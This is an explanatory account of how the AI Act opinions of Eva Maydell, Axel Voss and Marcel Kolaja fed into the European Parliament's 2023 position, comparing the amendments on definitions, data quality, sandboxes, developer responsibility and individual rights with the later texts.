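# The AI Act opinions of Eva Maydell, Axel Voss and Marcel Kolaja in the European Parliament

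## How a committee opinion enters Parliament's position on a law

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it, as it does nearly all EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each worked out changes to the proposal, and the two then negotiated a common text. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

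Parliament prepares its changes to a bill in committees. One committee, or sometimes two, leads on the bill, and others can send an opinion, which consists of amendments to the parts that concern their own field. A member called the opinion rapporteur drafts the opinion and negotiates its text within the committee. On the AI Act, Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian in the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was the rapporteur for the industry, research and energy committee (ITRE). Axel Voss, a German from the same group, was the rapporteur for legal affairs (JURI), and Marcel Kolaja, a Czech in the Greens/EFA group, for culture and education (CULT). Their committees adopted the opinions between June and September 2022. Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023, and it contains recognisable passages from the opinions. It is harder to establish whether the opinions were the reason, since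 members could propose the same wording in several other ways.

### The Commission's proposal and the committees in charge

The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021, according to a Council of the EU note on the later negotiations, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk their use carries. It banned four practices: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, "social scoring" by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places.

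Most of the text dealt with high-risk AI systems, which companies could sell only if the systems met certain requirements. A system was high-risk if it was part of a product that EU safety law already regulated, or if its use was listed in Annex III, which included education, employment and policing. Most duties fell on providers, who develop systems and put them on the market. They had to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and design their systems so that people could oversee them. Users, meaning the people or organisations operating the systems, had fewer duties. Parliament later renamed them "deployers". Separate transparency rules for systems such as chatbots and deepfakes were meant to ensure people knew they were dealing with a machine or looking at artificial images. Providers of other systems could sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

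The German news service Table.Media reported in *AI regulation* (2021) that the leaders of Parliament's political groups had ended a seven-month dispute over who should handle the AI Act. In early December, they split the lead between two committees, internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE). The two committees worked under a joint procedure, with one draft report and one vote. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, was lead rapporteur for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian in the liberal Renew group, was lead rapporteur for LIBE.

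The formal decision followed on 8 December 2021. The Dutch minutes of the sitting at which the President announced it, *Notulen van de vergadering van donderdag 16 december 2021* (European Parliament, 2021), list five committees for opinions. CULT, ITRE and JURI became associated committees, a stronger status under Rule 57 of Parliament's rules of procedure. The environment and transport committees, whose opinion rapporteurs were Susana Solís Pérez and Josianne Cutajar, could give only ordinary opinions.

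### From draft opinion to mandate

An opinion starts as a draft by its rapporteur. Kolaja's was on file by 21 March 2022, when the minutes of a joint meeting of the lead committees listed it among the documents (European Parliament, 2022). Other committee members then table amendments to the bill, often in large numbers. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, Axel Voss expects intense discussions in European Parliament* that members of the legal affairs committee had tabled some 600 by late March. The rapporteur seeks a majority among the political groups, and the committee votes. The resulting text is the committee's and can differ a good deal from the rapporteur's draft.

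The industry committee voted first, on 14 June 2022, and adopted Maydell's opinion by 61 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *Eva Maydell’s opinion report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022). The culture committee adopted Kolaja's by 24 votes to 0 the next day, according to Agence Europe's *Report on opinion of Marcel Kolaja on artificial intelligence adopted* (2022). Voss's committee approved his opinion on 5 September by 17 votes to 1, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). All three votes came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Parliament's later provisions on foundation models, the large models on which developers build chatbots and other applications, therefore reflected a debate that had changed since the opinions were adopted.

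After the vote, the committee sends its amendments to the lead committees. Under Rule 56 of the May 2023 edition of Parliament's rules (European Parliament, 2023), the lead committees had to vote on an opinion's amendments but could reject them. An ordinary opinion committee could not table amendments for the whole Parliament to consider, so it could not resubmit any that the lead committees had rejected.

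By then the opinions were competing with the draft report that Benifei and Tudorache had produced in April 2022 and with amendments from members of the lead committees, which took the numbering past 3,000. To produce a single text, the lead rapporteurs and the negotiators of the other groups merged competing amendments into compromises. Readers can follow individual amendments from the opinions in one batch of compromises, dated 21 October 2022 and preserved in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2022). At the head of each compromise, the drafters listed the amendments that it "covers", those that "fall" and those they had "parked" for later.

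In this batch, the drafters credited CULT's amendment 63 as a source for a new paragraph requiring the Commission to consult interested parties before adopting delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission can make without a new law. They also credited two amendments from members of the lead committees, one from the EPP and one from the Greens. CULT's amendment 62, on penalties, also counts as covered, but no sentence of the compromise is marked with its number. JURI's amendment 152, on confidentiality, fell. "Covered" can therefore mean anything from having its wording adopted to being effectively dropped. The batch was a first version and could still change.

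The lead committees discussed compromise amendments on 26 October 2022, in a meeting that lasted less than an hour. The attendance list in the European Parliament's *Minutes Meeting of Wednesday 26 October 2022* (2022) includes none of the three opinion rapporteurs, although the rules entitled them to be invited as advisers. Negotiations over the hardest questions continued into 2023. *Co-rapporteurs work toward European Parliament's AI Act position*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes new compromise texts on the definition of AI, the scope of the law, high-risk classification and the bans.

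On 11 May 2023 the lead committees adopted their report by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament (2023) published it on 22 May. The roll call shows that Kolaja voted in favour as a member and Maydell as a substitute. It does not list Voss. The report annexes all five opinions, and those of ITRE, CULT and JURI fill about 160 of its 665 pages.

Benifei told Agence Europe that he expected a large majority and no big changes in plenary, the sitting of all members. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's figures. It then sent the file back to the lead committees for talks with the Council. The amended text of that day was the negotiators' mandate, and the opinions have to be compared with it.

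### What Rule 57 gave the three committees

An associated committee had more influence than this route suggests. Under Rule 57, as the European Parliament described it, the committees involved agreed on a timetable, and their rapporteurs had to keep each other informed and try to agree on the texts they proposed. The chairs and rapporteurs also divided up the bill. An associated committee could have exclusive competence over some parts, which made it solely responsible for them within Parliament, and share competence over others with the lead committees.

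The lead committees had to accept the associated committee's amendments "without a vote" on matters within the associated committee's exclusive competence. If they failed to respect that competence, the associated committee could table its amendments directly in plenary. On shared matters, the lead committees could vote an amendment down, but the associated committee could then bring it to plenary. These protections did not cover its amendments on other matters.

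Neither the decision of December 2021 nor the cover page of the May 2023 report specifies which articles belonged to whom. Both establish only that the three committees were associated. The division itself appears in a one-page German overview from April 2023 by a law firm, Taylor Wessing's *KI-VO* (2023):

| Committee | Competence | Articles of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| ITRE | Exclusive | 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity), 55 (small companies and start-ups) |
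| JURI | Exclusive | 13 (information for users), 14 (human oversight), 52 (transparency for certain systems), 69 (codes of conduct) |
| CULT | A part in the decision | 6 (classification of high-risk systems) |

The entry for CULT fits the description of a shared competence. Article 6 also gives Annex III its force, so the committee could plausibly claim a say over the educational uses on that list, but the overview does not discuss this. The JURI entry has independent support. In March 2022 Table.Media reported, again under the title *AI regulation* (2022), that the legal affairs committee had exclusive powers over transparency requirements and human supervision. The same article described ITRE as merely advisory, so the law firm is the only source here for ITRE's exclusive competence over Articles 15 and 55.

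The cover page of JURI's opinion lacks the note "associated committee" that the other two carry, but the omission looks like a clerical slip. The plenary minutes of December 2021 cite Rule 57 for JURI, CULT and ITRE alike, and the minutes of the March 2022 joint meeting mark all three with an asterisk that the environment and transport committees do not have. The cover of Parliament's May 2023 report lists Voss, Maydell and Kolaja as rapporteurs for associated committees, and its procedural record gives 16 December 2021 as the date of the announcement for each.

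The rule numbers here are those used in the 2019 to 2024 Parliament. Parliament changed the procedure through a reform that took effect on 16 July 2024 (European Parliament, 2024). In the July 2025 edition of the Rules of Procedure, Rule 57 covers committee opinions in general (European Parliament, 2025).

### A test of influence

Before crediting an opinion with a passage in the mandate, one should check that the wording appears in the opinion but not in the Commission's proposal or the lead rapporteurs' draft of April 2022. The proposal is easy to check because Parliament prints the original text in a column beside each amendment.

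The April draft matters just as much, because Benifei and Tudorache had already moved far from the Commission's proposal. Tudorache defended the broadest possible definition of AI when the lead committees debated the draft on 11 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. The draft also extended the high-risk list to systems meant for children and systems that political parties use to sway voters, and it simplified redress. The October 2022 compromise batch attributes to the lead rapporteurs further amendments that would let the Commission itself impose fines. Where an opinion and the mandate agree on points like these, the lead rapporteurs are the more likely source.

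A passage can pass the test even if the opinion had little influence on it, for example because both texts drew on the same source. Maydell's committee aligned its definition of an AI system with the one already published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Nicola Beer, a German liberal who followed the ITRE opinion for the Renew group, also proposed the OECD's phrase "machine-based system", according to Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

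Members could also bypass the opinion and table the same amendment directly in the lead committees. Voss did so on a large scale, and Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 491 amendments under his name. On 13 June 2022, almost three months before his own committee voted, he asked the lead committees to cite the opinion of the European Central Bank and the joint opinion of the EU's data protection authorities in the preamble. Both citations are in the report of May 2023.

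On the same day, Voss tabled a recital (a paragraph of the preamble that explains the law's aims) about using AI to reach climate goals. ITRE adopted a very similar one a day later. Both describe AI as a "well-developed and ready-to-use technology", so one was almost certainly based on the other, or both on a shared draft. But ITRE wrote of "climate targets" and "Union companies", while Voss wrote of "carbon neutrality targets" and "European companies". The lead committees' report has Voss's wording on both points, though anyone who compared only the ITRE opinion with the final text would have credited Maydell's committee.

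Long runs of identical wording are better evidence that Parliament's text came from a committee opinion than a shared idea is. A match is stronger evidence still in an article under the opinion committee's exclusive competence, because the lead committees had to accept that committee's amendments there. In the rest of the bill, a match shows only that the text may have come from the opinion.

The test can also understate an opinion's influence. Kolaja's draft circulated a month before the lead rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, finished theirs, and Rule 57 required them and Kolaja to keep each other informed. If they took an idea from him in those weeks, it would appear in their April draft, and the test would count it as theirs.

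## Eva Maydell and the industry committee: definition, technical standards and sandboxes

Eva Maydell has represented Bulgaria in the European Parliament since 2014 and has worked mainly on education, entrepreneurship and technology, according to the biography in EuroTech's *Interview with Eva Maydell MEP* (2023). She became the industry committee's rapporteur on 11 January 2022, and her draft is dated 3 March.

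The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) opens with Maydell's four aims. First, she wanted more support for innovation, above all through regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings where companies can develop and test an AI system before selling it. Second, she wanted an internationally recognised definition of AI, with "high but realistic standards" for data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Third, she wanted to encourage industry to use AI by building public trust and dividing responsibility more clearly between developers and users. Fourth, she wanted to prepare the Act for changes in the technology and link it to the green transition. She thought the Commission's proposal demanded a lot from small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and start-ups and did too little for innovation in return.

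By the time Maydell spoke to EuroTech in July 2023, public debate had moved on to generative AI. She said lawmakers should not play "whack-a-mole" with each new technology, but should rely on general tools such as data checks, risk assessments and transparency. An open letter that March, signed by Elon Musk among others, had urged laboratories to pause AI research for at least six months. Maydell found it too alarmist and asked who would enforce a pause, though she agreed the subject needed more discussion.

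### What the committee changed in her draft

The draft contained 126 amendments. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), which the committee adopted in June, contains 83. The biggest omission was a proposed article on general-purpose AI systems, which others can adapt to many uses. Selling such a system would not in itself have brought it under the Act. A company that gave it a regulated use would have taken on the provider's duties, while the original developer would have registered the system and offered technical help. Maydell argued that a developer could not meet requirements tied to an "intended purpose" if the system had none, and that early regulation could stifle a young industry. In July 2023 she defended Parliament's new rules on foundation models as well-balanced.

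The committee also dropped her proposals to narrow the high-risk entries for recruitment and critical infrastructure and to limit authorities' access to source code. Some of the dropped amendments concerned articles assigned to the legal affairs committee, such as Articles 14 and 52. The industry committee added an advisory council, a definition of AI literacy, and a duty on users to register each use of an Annex III system in an EU database. The mandate made registration compulsory only for public authorities and the largest online platforms.

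Two passages from Maydell's draft reached the mandate even though the committee had rewritten one and dropped the other. The first is the climate recital that Voss tabled in the lead committees in June 2022. Her draft had used the same phrases, "carbon neutrality targets" and "European companies", three months earlier, so he probably copied her text, or both used the same source. The second lets SMEs and start-ups submit "any equivalent documentation meeting the same objectives" instead of the prescribed technical file, if the national authority approves. It is in Article 11 of the mandate but not in the adopted opinion, so it must have reached the lead committees some other way. The final Act gives small firms a simplified form instead.

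### The definition of AI

The definition of AI determines which systems the Act can cover. The Commission's version combined a general description with a list of techniques in Annex I, such as machine learning and statistical approaches. Maydell preferred the wording the OECD adopted in 2019.

| | Commission, 2021 | OECD, 2019 | ITRE, June 2022 | Mandate, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | "software" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
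| Autonomy | not mentioned | "varying levels of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Outputs | content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | predictions, recommendations, decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | predictions, recommendations, decisions |
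| What it influences | "the environments they interact with" | "real or virtual environments" | "real or virtual environments they interact with" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| List of techniques | Annex I | none | not in the definition, but Annex I remains | none |

Maydell wrote in the draft that if the EU wanted the Act to become a global standard, it could not alienate the countries with which it had agreed on the OECD text. Companies would also benefit from one definition inside and outside the Union. She described the definition as a shared competence of her committee, ITRE, so the committee could have defended its amendment in plenary.

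She also claimed that the OECD wording was narrower and would exclude software that was not really AI. This is doubtful for the version her committee adopted. Her draft definition still referred to Annex I, but the committee removed that reference. This left little except autonomy to separate an AI system from an ordinary program, and the committee defined autonomy loosely. A recital mentioned further features, such as building models from what the system perceives, but recitals only guide interpretation.

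Yet the committee kept the annex and the Commission's power to update it. It added a duty to consult developers and other interested parties, and reworded the entry on statistical methods. Under ITRE's definition, the list would no longer have determined what counted as AI, so these amendments look like leftovers from the draft, in which the annex still had a function.

The lead committees avoided this inconsistency by deleting Article 4, which contained the power to update the list. In a recital of the May 2023 report, the European Parliament distinguished AI from simpler software by its learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities. It also treated content as a form of prediction, so the mandate's definition does not list content separately.

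The shared phrases are poor evidence of ITRE's influence, because the OECD had published them first. GALA (2023), an alliance of advertising lawyers, also described the mandate's definition as aligned with the OECD's. The final Act has no list of techniques. It keeps most of the mandate's wording and adds that an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs.

### Data quality

Article 10 of the Commission's proposal required the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". ITRE asked providers to make "the best possible efforts" to ensure the data were relevant, representative and "appropriately vetted for errors" in view of the system's purpose. It dropped the completeness requirement and applied the quality criteria only as far as technically feasible. Providers could also rely on assurances from outside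 suppliers about some aspects of their data.

Europe.Table's *AI* (2022) reported on Maydell's draft on 9 March, under a headline about her wanting to "weaken requirements". She had already given her reasons in the draft, where she wrote that an error-free data set was not feasible, that requiring one could give users a false sense of a system's reliability, and that incomplete data could still be valuable.

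This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it does not fully answer the criticism. The Commission's text set a standard for the data themselves, whereas under ITRE's text a provider with poor data could argue that it had tried hard enough. Maydell's draft would also have moved breaches of Article 10 from the top tier of fines, which also covered the banned practices, to the tier capped at €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. The committee did not adopt that change, and it made some duties stricter. Providers would have to document the original purpose of data collection and look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights.

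The lead committees adopted ITRE's phrase "appropriately vetted for errors" but not its "best possible efforts". The mandate required data to be vetted and "as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose". It also repeated ITRE's clause on the original purpose of data collection and most of its wording on bias. It kept the limit of technical feasibility but not the right to rely on suppliers' assurances. If only the deployer held the data and the provider had no access to it, the provider could instead make the deployer responsible by contract.

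The final Act returns to the Commission's wording but qualifies it, requiring the data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". Maydell's objection to an absolute standard therefore prevailed, though the Act didn't use her committee's wording.

### Accuracy and benchmarking

Article 15 required high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The EU had no common way to measure these qualities, which Maydell saw as a gap. She argued that standards bodies could decide what a system had to achieve, but someone also had to establish how to test it. Her draft proposed a European benchmarking authority, either as a separate institute or as a subgroup of the planned European Artificial Intelligence Board, the body of national regulators. She modelled it on France's national metrology laboratory, the LNE, and a software-measurement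 group at the US standards institute.

The committee asked the Board to bring together national metrology (measurement) and benchmarking authorities and to issue non-binding guidance. It did not want a new authority, although the opinion's introduction still calls for the draft's "common European authority", apparently because nobody updated that text.

ITRE's other changes to Article 15 dealt mostly with security. Developers would have to follow the principle of "security by design and by default" and use state-of-the-art measures. The committee also extended the list of attacks that systems must withstand to include attacks on confidentiality and "model poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with pre-trained components.

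The mandate contains all nine of ITRE's amendments to Article 15, eight of them word for word. In the ninth, the lead committees replaced the Board with their proposed AI Office and added international measurement bodies. They also copied ITRE's mistakes. One sentence requires systems to be "resilient as regards to attempts" at interference, and another gives a role to the Board, which the same mandate replaces with the AI Office. This copying is consistent with Taylor Wessing's report that ITRE had exclusive competence over the article.

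In the final Act, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. Article 15 no longer includes the phrase "security by design and by default", but it keeps ITRE's longer list of attacks. Articles 10 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

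### Sandboxes and small firms

The Commission's proposal allowed member states to set up sandboxes but did not require them to. Maydell feared that national schemes would fragment the single market and that companies would exploit the differences between them, so she proposed an EU programme run by the Commission. The committee gave member states a larger role. They would establish the sandboxes with the Commission, which would support states with less experience.

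Under a new Annex IXa, companies would apply to the programme under transparent and competitive criteria. Before launching their systems, those admitted would receive help including preliminary registration, access to EU testing facilities, advice on certification and lists of investors. A contact point would answer questions about whether a product complied with the rules. The programme would also develop tools for testing accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so that firms could design their systems to comply from the start. Later it would help member states run "physical" sandboxes for AI embedded in products and "cyber" sandboxes for stand-alone software. The Commission would start each new phase only if the previous one had succeeded.

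In a separate recital, ITRE wanted sandboxes to become obligatory "as a next step". The mandate made them obligatory from the start, requiring every member state to have at least one running, alone or with others, by the day the Act began to apply. This went further than ITRE had asked, so the binding duty cannot simply have been copied from its proposal.

The link to Annex IXa is much clearer. Articles 53 and 53a of the mandate reuse several sentences from the annex, on the contact point, the Commission's "complementary role", the testing tools and the help before launch, though they do not create ITRE's programme, its two types of sandbox or its phases. The reused sentences were already in Maydell's draft of March 2022, a month before the lead rapporteurs finished theirs. Taylor Wessing's overview does not list Article 53 among ITRE's exclusive competences, so the lead committees were probably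 free to leave these sentences out.

They also offered participants more than ITRE had. SMEs and start-ups would normally have free access, and applicants would get an answer within three months. Authorities could not fine participants for breaches of the Act if they kept to the agreed plan and conditions and followed official guidance in good faith.

Article 55, the other article in ITRE's exclusive competence, contained most of the help for small firms outside the sandboxes. Maydell quoted Commission estimates that an SME would pay roughly €9,500 to €14,500 for compliance and its assessment for a high-risk system, before consultants and internal costs. ITRE extended the article, which had covered micro and small firms, to medium-sized ones, and gave SMEs and start-ups established in the Union priority access to sandboxes. The fees for conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system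 meets the requirements, would depend on a firm's stage of development and market demand as well as its size. The Commission would have to monitor compliance costs and work with member states to lower them.

The mandate includes all six of ITRE's amendments to Article 55 word for word. Much of their substance remains in Article 62 of the final Act, including priority access, lower fees and help for SMEs to take part in standard-setting. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one sandbox, and the 2024 text set a deadline of 2 August 2026. Access is generally free for SMEs.

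### The research exemption

The Commission's proposal did not mention research. Maydell told EuroTech that this was presumably because the Act applied to products only once they were on the market, but she wanted an explicit exemption for research. ITRE proposed two exemptions. The first covered research activities that did not lead to a system being sold or put into service, as long as they respected fundamental rights. The second covered systems built and used solely for scientific research "in the general interest of the Union".

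The mandate has a single exemption, for research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and it allows the Commission to adopt further rules against abuse. Maydell said her committee had been the first to adopt such language and that she was glad it had "stayed". ITRE did vote before the other two committees, but this does not show who wrote the text.

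ITRE wanted a recital to ensure that the Act "does not otherwise affect" research, but nothing in the recital explains the "otherwise". The word makes sense in the mandate's version, which first excludes systems developed only for scientific research and then says that the Act should not otherwise affect research. Maydell's draft has the same unexplained "otherwise", so she had probably shortened an earlier text that the lead committees later used more fully. That text may have come from the Council, which, as she noted, had made similar changes.

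The final Act contains both exemptions. The exemption for systems built solely for research, which the mandate had mentioned only in its recital, is now in Article 2(6). The wording is very close to ITRE's but omits the condition about the Union's general interest.

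## Axel Voss and the legal affairs committee: principles, responsibility, individual rights and enforcement

Axel Voss, a German lawyer, had steered the EU's 2019 copyright directive through Parliament. When he became the legal affairs committee's rapporteur on the AI Act in January 2022, he was also finishing the final report of Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence. That report, which Parliament adopted in May 2022, warned that the EU had fallen behind in the global race for technological leadership.

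In Mangin's spring 2022 interview, *‘AI Act’, Axel Voss fears impact of GDPR*, Voss said he feared that Europe would become "a kind of colony" if it did not lead in AI. His main worry was data, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing personal data without a legal basis, while developers need a lot of good data to train their systems. Voss wanted to revise the GDPR "surgically" but thought this would take years. In the meantime, he hoped regulatory sandboxes could serve as freer zones for development. He also wanted a definition of AI closer to the OECD's and a shorter list of high-risk systems, limited to critical uses in critical areas.

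Little of this is in the text his committee adopted that September. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) contains 154 amendments, and none changes the definition of an AI system, the classification rules in Article 6 or the data requirements in Article 10. On data protection, the committee mostly added safeguards. For example, users of emotion recognition systems would need people's consent. Social Democrats, liberals and Greens voted for the opinion alongside the EPP, and much of it looks like a compromise between them.

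Voss had a second way to influence the mandate. Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024) identifies him as a shadow rapporteur, a member who negotiates a bill for a political group. Where the mandate matches his committee's opinion, he may have secured the text in those negotiations.

### General principles

JURI's Article 4a would have required everyone who develops or operates AI to respect six principles: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; and social and environmental well-being. The committee defined each in a sentence. Human agency and oversight, for instance, meant that AI should be "a tool that serves people" and that people should be able to control it.

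The article's second paragraph greatly weakened the first. Providers and users of high-risk systems would comply with the principles by meeting the Act's existing requirements. For all other systems, the committee only "strongly encouraged" voluntary application, which seems to have left operators of low-risk systems with no clear obligation.

Kolaja's committee had adopted its own Article 4a in June, so the idea was not JURI's alone. The names of the principles come from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the Commission that published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019, so they are not evidence of influence either. JURI acknowledged this source in a recital.

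The definitions are better evidence, because Article 4a of the mandate repeats JURI's six almost word for word. Both texts leave out accountability, the expert group's seventh requirement, and both refer standards bodies to an "Article 40(2b)" that neither text contains. According to Rocking Robots, the lead rapporteurs' office circulated a proposal for general principles before one of the negotiating meetings. Benifei and Tudorache therefore proposed the principles in the negotiations, but Parliament adopted JURI's wording.

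They also weakened the duty. Operators only had to "make every effort" to follow the principles, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the mandate. The final Act has no such article. Its recital 27 lists the expert group's seven principles, with accountability still undefined. It defines the other six in words very close to JURI's but attributes the definitions to the expert group.

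Shared wording can be hard to credit to one person, as a smaller match shows. JURI added to recital 3 that AI brings benefits "if developed in accordance with relevant general principles", and the lead committees' report of May 2023, as published by the European Parliament, has the same phrase. But Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists a JURI amendment that differs mainly in calling the principles "ethical". Leitão-Marques is a Portuguese Socialist, so the phrase probably came to the opinion from outside Voss's group.

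### Who is responsible for an adapted system

Suppose a software firm buys a general-purpose language system from its developer and adapts it to rank job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use under Annex III. Under JURI's Article 23a, this adaptation would make the firm a "new provider" with all the duties of a provider, including technical documentation, conformity assessment and corrective action if the system broke the rules.

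An employer that bought the finished tool would be a user. It would have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, assess the risks of its own use and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the employer adapted the general-purpose system itself, it would be the provider.

The original developer would keep many duties too. Normally, Article 23a released the first provider when another company took over. If a company put its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, for example, the original maker would owe it only information. Developers of general-purpose systems got no such release. If their system could serve a high-risk use, they would have to:

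- meet the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, instructions, design for human oversight, accuracy and security;
- carry out a conformity assessment and monitor the system after selling it;
- assess foreseeable misuse and take measures against it;
- give the new provider the information it needed to comply, while protecting their own trade secrets.

This was almost the reverse of Maydell's draft, which left the developer with very few duties. But the last paragraph of Article 23a might have partly undermined this approach. It stated that third parties supplying software, including "general purpose application programming interfaces", were not providers. Many AI developers sell access to their models through such interfaces, and some could have argued that the paragraph exempted them.

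JURI probably drew on drafts of the Council's position when it wrote these rules. The Council's position of December 2022 has an Article 23a with the same title, a nearly identical definition of general-purpose AI and a very similar list of duties. Governments had been working on drafts of it for months before JURI voted.

Under the mandate, the software firm in the hiring example would still become the provider if it substantially modified the system. The original developer would no longer be a provider of that product, but would have to hand over documentation and give technical access or other help. National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) explains that the mandate also introduced separate rules for foundation models, which it distinguished from general-purpose AI systems. Developers of foundation models would have to reduce foreseeable risks,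 check their data, test their models and register them, whether or not anyone used a model for hiring. Developers of generative models would also need safeguards against illegal content and would have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training.

JURI made the developer's duties depend on a possible high-risk use, while the mandate attached them to the model itself. Article 23a is therefore unlikely to be the origin of Parliament's foundation model rules. The final Act follows the mandate, though it uses the term "general-purpose AI models" and reserves the heaviest duties for models that pose systemic risks. It also contains some of Article 23a's wording on rebranded systems, but that could equally have come from the Council.

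### Open source, business customers and the military

JURI wanted to keep open-source AI outside the Act until someone put it into service or charged for it, including for hosting or technical support. Volunteers who published a model free of charge would have had no duties, while a company that sold a recruitment tool based on it would have had all the duties of a provider. The committee argued on economic grounds, citing Commission research that open-source software adds €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP.

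The mandate's exemption is narrower. It covers AI components under free and open-source licences, unless a provider builds them into a high-risk system or one subject to the bans or transparency rules, and it excludes foundation models. JURI's influence is easier to see in the mandate's recital than in the rule. The recital gives the same range of €65 billion to €95 billion and the same list of things that users may do with the software, from "run" and "copy" to "improve". The final Act extends the exemption from components to whole AI systems, with similar exceptions. It also frees developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risks.

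Parliament rejected two of JURI's other proposals on scope. The first would have exempted systems used "in a strictly business-to-business environment" from the high-risk rules, provided that they posed no risk to health, safety, the environment or fundamental rights. Agence Europe singled out this exemption and the one for research when it reported the committee's vote. The condition made the exemption narrower than it sounds. The software firm in the hiring example sells only to businesses, but its product affects the rights of job applicants, so it would not have qualified.

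Neither the mandate nor the final Act includes the exemption. Voss did get part of what he wanted in another way, because the mandate treated an Annex III system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. This condition resembles the narrower scope he had called for in spring 2022, but it wasn't in his committee's opinion.

The second proposal was to delete the Commission's exclusion of AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The committee gave no reason. Deletion would have removed the clearest statement that the Act did not apply to armies, though it might not have brought them under the Act, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The mandate kept the exclusion, and the final Act widened it to defence and national security.

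### Transparency, human oversight and individual rights

In a 2023 JURIST interview, *Axel Voss of the European Parliament Discusses Europe's New AI Act*, Voss called the Act "a kind of a product regulation" into which lawmakers were trying to integrate fundamental rights for the first time. Product law mainly regulates manufacturers and sellers. The Commission's proposal followed that model and gave people affected by an AI system no right to complain or receive an explanation.

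Under Article 69c, which the legal affairs committee (JURI) proposed, a rejected job applicant could ask how the employer had reached its decision, and the employer would have to explain the AI system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the input data. The explanation would be due when the employer announced the decision, unless the applicant had agreed to do without one. The committee also wanted systems that cannot explain their decisions to include a clear notice of this.

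Article 69a allowed people and companies to complain to a national authority, which would have to give a first response within three months and a decision within six. Under Article 69b, they could go to court if the authority infringed their rights or failed to act. The article's remedies included repair, replacement and price reductions, which would make more sense in a dispute with a seller than with a regulator.

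| | Commission, 2021 | JURI, 2022 | Mandate, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to an authority | none | people and companies, with a decision in six months | people and groups of people | people and companies |
| Right to take the authority to court | none | yes | yes | not in the Act |
| Explanation of a decision | none | any AI system | high-risk systems | most Annex III systems |
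| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for some other grave cases |

The case for JURI's influence is strongest for the right to an explanation. The mandate copied a long passage of JURI's Article 69c, from the "role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" to the "related input data", and part of it is in Article 86 of the final Act. The mandate limited the right to high-risk systems. It also improved on JURI's text, which covered only decisions with "legal effects", by adding decisions that affect a person in a similarly significant way. Under JURI's wording, an employer could have argued that turning down an applicant has no legal effect.

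The case is weaker for complaints and court action. The lead rapporteurs' April 2022 draft already dealt with redress. JURI numbered its articles 69a to 69c, but in its cross-references they are 68a to 68c, the numbers they have in the mandate, so the committee may have adapted a text that the lead rapporteurs also used. The European Parliament mentions both complaints and explanations in its summary of the final law. The Act does not include the right to take an authority to court, so complainants must rely on national law for that.

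The 72-hour limit is also weak evidence, because the GDPR already gave companies 72 hours to report data breaches and any member could have borrowed the figure. With it, JURI proposed that providers should not have to report an incident twice if another EU law already required a report.

JURI's influence is much clearer in Articles 13 and 14, on transparency and human oversight, which were in its exclusive competence. JURI's version of Article 13 required providers to use all available technical means to make a high-risk system's output interpretable, so that users could explain decisions to the people affected. The mandate contains this passage word for word, including the term "user" instead of "deployer".

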